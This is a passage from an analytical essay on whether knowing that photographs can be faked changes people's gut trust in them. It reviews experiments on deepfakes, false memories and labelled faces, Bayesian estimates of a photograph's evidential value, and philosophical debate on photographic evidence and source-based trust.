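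The warning didn't work better when the witness was less credible. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions reduced the deepfake's effect by only about half. In the first experiment, British participants trusted the witness more in the version with an Indian accent, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people may notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily when its accent is like their own.

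Psychologists use the term "continued influence" for the lasting effect of information that people know to be false. One explanation is that a correction removes part of the story without replacing it. A reader who learns that the accusation against Whittaker is fake no longer knows who was driving, and may go back to the only suspect they were given. This explanation doesn't depend on pictures. The experiments can't show whether the same accusation in writing, with the same warning, would have had as much influence, because the people who saw no video also never heard anyone accuse Whittaker.

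### Feelings and memories that outlast belief

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) is a news report on work by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, in which more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands saw either genuine footage or a deepfake of a politician. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinion of the politicians still fell, most of all among supporters. A fact-check made the deepfakes even less believable but did not restore the politicians' reputations.

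The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, and it may have come from the association alone. A person can link Pelosi with the riot and feel some distaste without having the impression that she made the speech, so a change in liking is only weak evidence about gut trust.

Memory is closer to gut trust, because remembering something usually involves a sense that it happened. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) tried to separate memory from belief. Twenty people copied simple actions, such as clapping, on camera. Two days later they watched a recording into which the researchers had inserted doctored clips, suggesting that the participants had also performed two other actions. Four hours after that, the researchers told them which clips were fake. Participants rated how strongly they believed they had performed each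 action and how strongly they remembered performing it, on eight-point scales.

| | Before the truth | After the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: faked actions | 5.93 | 2.63 |
| Belief: actions neither performed nor shown | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| Memory: faked actions | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Memory: actions neither performed nor shown | 2.33 | 2.55 |

Learning the truth completely removed the false belief but only weakened the false memory, leaving about a third of the increase in memory ratings. For a quarter of the faked actions, people rated their memory at least three points higher than their belief. The psychologist Jean Piaget described the same experience. He remembered someone trying to kidnap him as an infant, and the memory remained after he learned that his nanny had made up the story.

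This experiment is the clearest evidence that an impression of the past can survive after a person stops believing it. But it had only 20 participants, 18 of them women, and it concerned people's own actions rather than news photographs. The surviving memories were also faint. When participants described them in detail, including how vivid they were, their answers did not differ significantly from their answers about actions they had neither performed nor seen in the recording.

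Other research suggests that thoroughly explaining a fake can undo its effects. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a first-year student quickly made political deepfakes with easily available online tools. Among 443 participants, the videos created false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. The researchers then told participants the truth, and a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable changes to their beliefs or memories.

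The difference from the experiments with warnings may lie in how much people learned. In a debriefing, the researchers tell participants that the scandal never took place and why the video exists, which gives them a complete explanation. A study of stage magic is consistent with this. In *Fake science*, Lan, Mohr and colleagues (2018) had 90 students watch a performer find a hidden coin, supposedly by reading a volunteer's body language. Students who knew that he belonged to a magic association were as likely as the others to think that he had used psychological skills. In related research, such information made a difference only once people learned how the trick worked.

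If that also holds for pictures, a fact-check that shows the original photograph should work better than a label saying "altered". For a wholly generated image, a fact-checker could explain who made it and what really happened.

### Smiles labelled fake

All the experiments so far asked people questions after they had seen a picture. Brain recordings can detect a response within a fraction of a second, which makes them useful for studying first impressions. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 30 people while they looked at photographs of smiling, neutral and angry faces. The word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared about a second before each face. All the photographs were of real people, so any difference between the two conditions had to come from what the participants believed.

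Participants rated smiles as slightly less positive when the faces were labeled "FAKE" (73.1 against 75.0 on a 101-point scale), and took longer to rate them. The label seemed to have a similar effect on brain responses. Between 200 and 350 milliseconds after a face appeared, responses to smiling and neutral faces differed by 0.54 microvolts when people thought the faces were real, which was statistically significant, but by only 0.28 microvolts when they thought the faces were fake, which was not. Angry faces had much the same effect under either label.

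This evidence that knowledge can change a first impression is weaker than it looks, because the direct comparison found no significant difference between 0.28 and 0.54. Eiserbeck and colleagues acknowledge this and base their firmest conclusion on the ratings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* goes further than the data allow when it describes the early emotional response as having largely disappeared.

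That study, from October 2026, also recorded the brain activity of 30 people. Half of its 240 faces were AI-generated, and each face was labeled "Made with AI", labeled "Made by a human", or left unlabeled, regardless of its true origin. Labels seemed to strengthen an early brain response linked to attention, and labels that contradicted the picture's true origin seemed to strengthen a later one linked to re-evaluation, but the range of plausible values for each effect included zero. The labels had no detectable effect on the emotional response or on how quickly people first looked at the face.

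People's eyes made more and shorter stops on pictures with a label, though total looking time was about the same. The count included the corner where the label sat, so some of the extra stops may have been on the label itself. The early brain response also seems to reflect the presence of a label more than its content. These changes may therefore show only that viewers noticed the label, not that they began to see the face as fake.

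Brain responses to real and AI-generated faces can also differ when people have no reason to think about authenticity. Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, recorded brain activity in people who were watching for faces with a bluish tint. The AI-generated faces produced stronger responses at several stages, including some that the researchers link to familiarity. In an earlier test, students from the same university had recognised only 33% of these AI-generated faces as artificial. The most likely cause of the stronger responses is the faces' appearance, since image generators tend to produce faces close to the average. The result doesn't suggest that fakes trigger unconscious distrust, because unusually familiar faces are, if anything, easier to trust.

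### Influence without trust

Suppose a viewer is warned that a video of an official confessing to taking a bribe is fake, but still thinks the official took it. One explanation is that the video still looks like a real confession to the viewer, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you measure them. In that case, the viewer's gut trust would have survived the warning. But there are several other explanations, and the experiments with warnings can't rule them out.

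The viewer may simply doubt the warning. Imagine that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the official is guilty before seeing the video, and would put it at 95% if the confession were real. After the warning, they think that there is a 70% chance that the video is fake. Their estimate of guilt should then be

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 95% = 35.5%

After seeing the video, the viewer has reasonably more than tripled their estimate of guilt, to 35.5%. Doubt about whether the video is fake probably explains a good part of the results. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, people who had been warned rated the chance that the video was a deepfake at only 0.76 on a scale from −3 to +3, slightly below "maybe yes". But doubt can't easily explain everything, because about half of those who called the video fake gave a verdict of guilty, and 35.5% is well short of what that verdict requires.

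Some participants may have treated the task as a story, much as viewers of a crime drama will say that the butler is guilty without believing that they watched a real crime. John Carter doesn't exist, and participants learned almost nothing about him outside the video. Clark and Lewandowsky say that they can't rule out confusion caused by a fictional character in a fictional deepfake, though none of the participants' written explanations mentioned it.

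Familiarity and imagination could explain Nash's results even if people no longer trusted the images. A picture of placards and riot police makes protest easier to think about, and people may mistake that ease for a memory of the event, much as repetition makes a claim seem truer. The picture could also remind people of news footage of other protests, which they then confuse with the relay. Nash favours explanations of this kind, but the experiments didn't test them directly. Nash also describes earlier experiments with doctored video in which credibility explained most of the effect on people's beliefs and familiarity probably explained the rest. Any influence that remains after a warning may therefore come mainly from familiarity.

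*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* also supports this view, because its deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text at planting false memories. If text can work as well, a video's resemblance to real footage may not be what changes people's minds. However, the study did not compare text and video after a warning, when gut trust might matter most.

These objections weaken the case that gut trust survives a warning, but they don't show that it disappears. A viewer who relied on a video less after a warning may have seen it differently, or seen it as before and discounted it. The brain recordings can't show which happened, because they measured attention and emotion, not gut trust.

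### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could use a real but little-known event, such as a town's half-marathon. One group would see a photograph of it doctored to show fights among the spectators and labeled as fake. Another would see a detailed painting of the same scene, with a label saying that the artist had invented the fights. Half of each group would also see the genuine photograph and a list of everything that had been added. Later, everyone would estimate how many fights had broken out, and the researchers would compare their answers with those of people who had seen only the genuine photograph.

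| What keeps the influence going | Photograph compared with painting | After people see the original |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving gut trust | The photograph has more influence | Some influence remains |
| Familiarity or imagination | Both have about the same influence | Some influence remains |
| Doubt about the label | The photograph has more influence | The influence disappears |

The painting would have to be as vivid as the photograph, or the photograph might have more influence simply because it was easier to remember. People should also earn money for accurate estimates, so that they have a reason to disregard the fake. A real event would avoid the problem that a fictional character's guilt has no true answer.

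This would show whether a label changes gut trust in one picture. Testing the Depth premise itself would take longer. For several weeks, two groups would see the same mixture of real photographs and realistic fakes, but only one group would learn which pictures were fake. Both groups would then say as fast as possible whether new, ordinary photographs contained a car. If the group that had learned about the fakes hesitated more than both the other group and people who had only read an article about deepfakes, learning which pictures were fake would have changed their first impressions. The researchers would need to repeat the task a month later and on a different device to check whether the distrust lasted and carried over.

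## How much trust does a photograph deserve when fakes are common?

If learning about fakes made photographs look less real at first glance, it would help people who trust photographs too much and harm people who trust them about right. Gut trust is well calibrated when its strength matches how often it is right. Nearly all the photographs that strike a person as almost certainly real should show something that happened, and those that look doubtful should be fake about as often as they seem likely to be.

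### One photograph as evidence

A viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a riot broke out in a city last night, and then sees a photograph of burning cars. If there was a riot, the chance of seeing such a photograph is 50%. If there was no riot, a picture like this could still turn up because somebody faked it, and the chance of that is 1%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

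P(riot, given the photo) = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.100 / 0.108 ≈ 93%

Now suppose faking becomes so easy that the chance of seeing such a picture without a riot rises to 10%. The calculation becomes

0.100 / (0.100 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.100 / 0.180 ≈ 56%

The picture looks the same in both cases, so a viewer whose first impressions formed when 1% of photographs were fake would still feel about 93% sure.

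How much trust a photograph deserves also depends on what it shows and where it comes from. In the table, the 50% stays the same and the other two numbers change.

| Event | Belief before the photo | Belief after, if a false picture had a 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm that forecasters had predicted | 90% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| A riot | 20% | 99% | 93% | 56% |
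| The arrest of a head of government | 1% | 83% | 34% | 5% |

A newspaper that checks its pictures carefully might belong in the 0.1% column and an anonymous account in the 10% column, even when both appear in the same feed. The overall share of fakes matters only as far as it changes the chance that a particular kind of photo from a particular source is fake. Forgers also choose their subjects, so many fake photos of arrests need not be a reason to trust holiday photos less.

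A fake can also show an event that did happen. Ian Weber's fake picture of Maduro's capture added almost nothing to the news, which Trump had already announced, and it was poor evidence about anything else it showed.

### Seeing through photographs

Kendall Walton argues in *Transparent Pictures* (1984) that photographs seem so different from other pictures because people see through them. He means this literally, so that someone looking at an old family photograph sees the dead relatives themselves, as one sees a distant ship through a telescope. He bases this on the familiar contrast with drawings, which show what their makers believed.

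Many philosophers thought Walton's claim that we see objects through photographs was too strong. Some objected that seeing something involves knowing roughly where it is, which a photograph doesn't tell you. Walton replied that someone who sees a carnation through a long chain of mirrors still sees it, despite having no idea where it is. In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin revise the objection so that seeing requires information about the object's location, but the viewer doesn't have to be able to use it. The mirrors carry this information because moving the carnation would change the image in the last mirror. A photograph doesn't, because when a viewer carries it across the room, their position relative to its subject changes but the image stays the same.

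That seems a good reason to deny that people literally see through photographs, but the dispute settles little about trust. Walton's thesis is about pictures taken with a camera. On his view, people see someone's grandmother through a photograph of her but not through an AI-generated portrait, and the two may look exactly alike.

On Cohen and Meskin's account, photographs carry information about how things looked in the same way that a thermometer carries information about a room. The room is much more likely to be at 72°F when the thermometer reads 72 than when it doesn't. Some painted portraits carry information too, but a viewer can't usually tell an accurate portrait from a flattering one, whereas people recognise a photograph as a photograph and believe that photographs in general are informative. In *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, a later reply to a critic, they stress that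 people take a picture as evidence only if they recognise it as belonging to a kind they believe to be informative. People can therefore take drawings in a bird guide as evidence too.

Cohen and Meskin think that photographs could lose their standing as evidence, because it rests on the history of how people have used them. AI images threaten that standing because viewers sort pictures by how they look, and many pictures that look like photographs were not taken with a camera. A real photograph still depends on its scene just as closely, but looking like a photograph is now weaker evidence that a picture has this connection to a scene.

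### How much information fakes destroy

Don Fallis made a similar argument about video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), he argues that people trust recordings partly because they took so much time and money to fake, and that videos carry less information once faking them is quick and cheap.

A common measure of the information in a signal is the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. By this measure, the photograph in the riot example carries log₂(0.926 / 0.20) ≈ 2.2 bits when false pictures are rare and about 1.5 bits when they are common. It loses about a third of its information, which is serious but far from total.

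In *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that deepfakes may cause more false alarms but conclude that the threat might still be negligible. They compare photographs and videos with the signals animals send one another. Birds flee from alarm calls even though some are false, because fleeing needlessly harms them much less than a hawk attack would. The comparison is useful because it considers the harm from each kind of mistake, which the amount of information a photograph carries leaves out, but it doesn't show that believing fake photographs does little harm.

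Other philosophers ask whether a viewer can still know things from pictures. The usual example is a driver in a county full of barn facades who happens to stop at the only real barn. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but only by luck. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* raises the same problem for online videos, since a viewer who believes a genuine one could easily have formed the same belief from a deepfake.

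One reply is that good deepfakes are rare in what people watch, so the risk is low. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that this reply would undermine the theory it is meant to save, Duncan Pritchard's theory of knowledge. That theory has to explain why a lottery ticket holder doesn't know before the draw that the ticket will lose, however long the odds, so it can't treat a low chance of error as enough for knowledge. That may be right, but calibrated trust requires less than knowledge. A ticket holder who is 99.9999% sure of losing has judged correctly, and a viewer can likewise be right to be 97% sure that a photograph is real.

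### A check on what people say

Regina Rini worries less about whether viewers believe a particular fake than about how people will behave once recordings no longer settle arguments. A recording can expose a lie, as in 1974, when President Nixon resigned after a tape contradicted months of denials. Far more often, people speak carefully because somebody may have recorded the event. Rini fears that repeated public disputes over recordings would reduce them to another kind of testimony, no more reliable than the person who supplies them, and that witnesses would then have less reason to be honest.

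Rini considers the objection that Photoshop caused no such disaster, and answers in part that people could still check photographs against video. When an odd still of Joe Biden apparently nibbling his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for a video of the moment and found one. Rini also expected machine learning to make it possible to produce fakes in bulk, and that prediction has held up well.

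Another objection to Rini is that people should never have relied so heavily on recordings, so losing the habit might do them good. On this view, a fall in gut trust would be welcome. Rini replies that this sets too high a standard, because evidence doesn't have to be nearly infallible to be worth having. Even if the new habits were better, the transition would be harmful, since nobody alive grew up without recordings. People might become too credulous or paranoid. People who tend to be disbelieved would lose most. Phone videos, for example, have let Black Americans prove police brutality to a public that might not have taken their word for it.

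Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that relying on a photograph is like reading the time from a watch. Someone who does so depends on the people who design, make and repair watches without trusting any one of them in particular, so this is neither seeing for oneself nor trusting an individual. Fakes break the rules of photography, but people have always broken those rules to some extent. An editor wrote in 1898 that "Everybody 'fakes'", yet news photography went on to become trustworthy, partly because photographers turned "faker" into an insult. Ordinary film misled people too, because until the 1980s manufacturers tuned it to white skin, and it often hid darker faces in shadow. The loss is therefore a matter of degree, and Habgood-Coote adds that if today's fakes made knowledge from recordings impossible, there would have been little of it in the past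 either.

The history is persuasive evidence against the idea of a golden age, but part of the case is out of date. In 2023 Habgood-Coote called most deepfakes unconvincing, citing one of President Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on its neck. That judgment no longer holds for AI-generated pictures.

Habgood-Coote notes that Rini would say ranking videos by their source treats them as testimony and so concedes Rini's point. It does, but people rank witnesses all the time and learn a great deal from them. "Photograph" becomes a less useful category for deciding what to believe, because the chance that a picture is false can stay near 0.1% for one publisher while it rises past 10% for another.

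### Three policies for a viewer

Suppose the viewer from earlier sees 1,000 photographs, 100 of them fake. Friends and outlets with good records supply 700, of which only 10 are fake. The other 300 come from unfamiliar accounts, and 90 of those are fake. The viewer could believe everything, doubt everything, or believe familiar sources and doubt the rest. Suppose also that checking a doubted picture takes one minute and always shows whether it is fake.

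| Policy | Fakes believed without a check | Real photographs doubted | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe by default | 100 | 0 | none |
| Doubt by default | 0 | 900 | 1,000 minutes |
| Judge by the source | 10 | 210 | 300 minutes |

Without the checks, believing everything produces the fewest mistakes, 100 against 220 for judging by the source, because even unfamiliar accounts post mostly real photographs in this example. Judging by the source prevents 90 mistaken beliefs but adds 210 mistaken doubts, so it is better only if believing a fake is more than about 2.3 times as bad as doubting a real photograph. Extending the doubt to friends and good newspapers would prevent another 10 mistaken beliefs but add 690 mistaken doubts, which would be justified only if believing a fake were at least 69 times as bad.

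A viewer who is only curious about a photograph of a snowstorm loses little by believing it, but should be much harder to convince when a picture comes with a request for money. In both cases, the viewer is judging the photograph by its subject and the stakes as well as its source.

Checking every photograph takes almost 17 hours. Checking those from unfamiliar accounts takes 300 minutes and turns up about one fake every three minutes, while checking the rest takes 700 minutes and turns up one every 70 minutes. Fallis makes the general point in *Seeing is not believing* that time and energy are limited, so people need sources they can "simply trust without a lot of verifying".

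Cuihua Shen, who led the experiment with six fake images, objects to making scepticism the default. Shen told UC Davis in August 2026 that believing one's eyes used to save mental effort, and that default scepticism is "so inefficient because it puts the burden on individuals". Shen compares the problem to a reservoir that a handful of people can pollute for everyone. The comparison suggests that checking pictures shouldn't be left to each viewer. But platforms may profit from the attention that false pictures attract, and government regulation has its own risks. Singapore's 2019 law penalises people and platforms that share content deemed false, and critics say that ministers can use it to silence opponents.

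Shen's argument is about who pays for the checking, and it doesn't show that default belief is accurate.

Trust calibrated to the source would work better than any of the three policies. The viewer would then be about 99% confident in pictures from familiar sources and 70% confident in pictures from strangers. Calibration alone isn't enough, because being 90% confident in every picture would also match the overall share of real ones. A general fall in gut trust, from near-certainty to 70% for every picture, would improve the viewer's response to strangers' pictures but worsen it for the 700 that deserved trust.

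### Credits as a guide to the source

Viewers can't easily judge a picture by its source when the source is a stranger, but credits that explain how the picture was made might help. LeeYouk, working with Karrie Karahalios at the MIT Media Lab, built a prototype for *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) in which creators state which AI tools they used and why, and mark the AI-generated parts of an image. Viewers can see a creator's past disclosures and the verdict of an automatic detector, and can blur the generated parts. Fifteen creators then posted images about the US-Iran conflict, and fifteen other people judged posts on the same subject.

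The viewers used the disclosures and histories to judge trustworthiness, but they didn't consistently trust what a picture showed when they approved of its disclosure. That is sensible, because a creator can be honest about having invented a scene. The study had few participants, and they knew it was about disclosure, so the result is little evidence of how credits would affect anyone's first impression.

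Credits also favor dishonest creators unless dishonesty is penalized. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. Creators who say nothing avoid that loss of trust. A public history of honest disclosures is meant to offset it, though a forger can always open a new account.

Viewers may also wrongly take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. An audit that LeeYouk describes found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in a sample of high-risk subjects. If platforms labelled a third of all fakes and no real photographs, about 7% of the unlabelled pictures in a feed that was 10% fake would still be fake. Another experiment that LeeYouk cites found that labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

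### Thinking harder or checking elsewhere

Viewers can't easily calibrate their first impressions, because they never find out about most of the fakes they believe. They could correct an impression by thinking about it or looking for evidence outside the picture.

Thinking about a picture's source and subject is more useful than thinking about the picture itself, because it brings in facts that the picture doesn't contain. It takes only a moment to ask who posted a picture and what they want. People miss many fakes even when they are looking for them. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) found in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* that specific advice can help, but such advice goes out of date.

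Outside checks help more than reflection, and they work even if the picture still looks real. Pilots flying in cloud can feel level while the plane is turning, so they learn to follow their instruments instead of trying to feel the turn more accurately. For a photograph, the equivalent checks are other pictures, reporters on the scene, a fact-checker who finds the original, or a signed record of where the file came from. Reflection is best used to decide which pictures need such a check.

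A check helps only if it is independent of the picture. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. In the riot example, where a false picture has a 10% chance of appearing, one photograph raises belief that the riot happened from 20% to 56%, and a second from an unconnected witness raises it to 86%. If whoever faked the first photograph could as easily have faked the second, belief should stay close to 56%.
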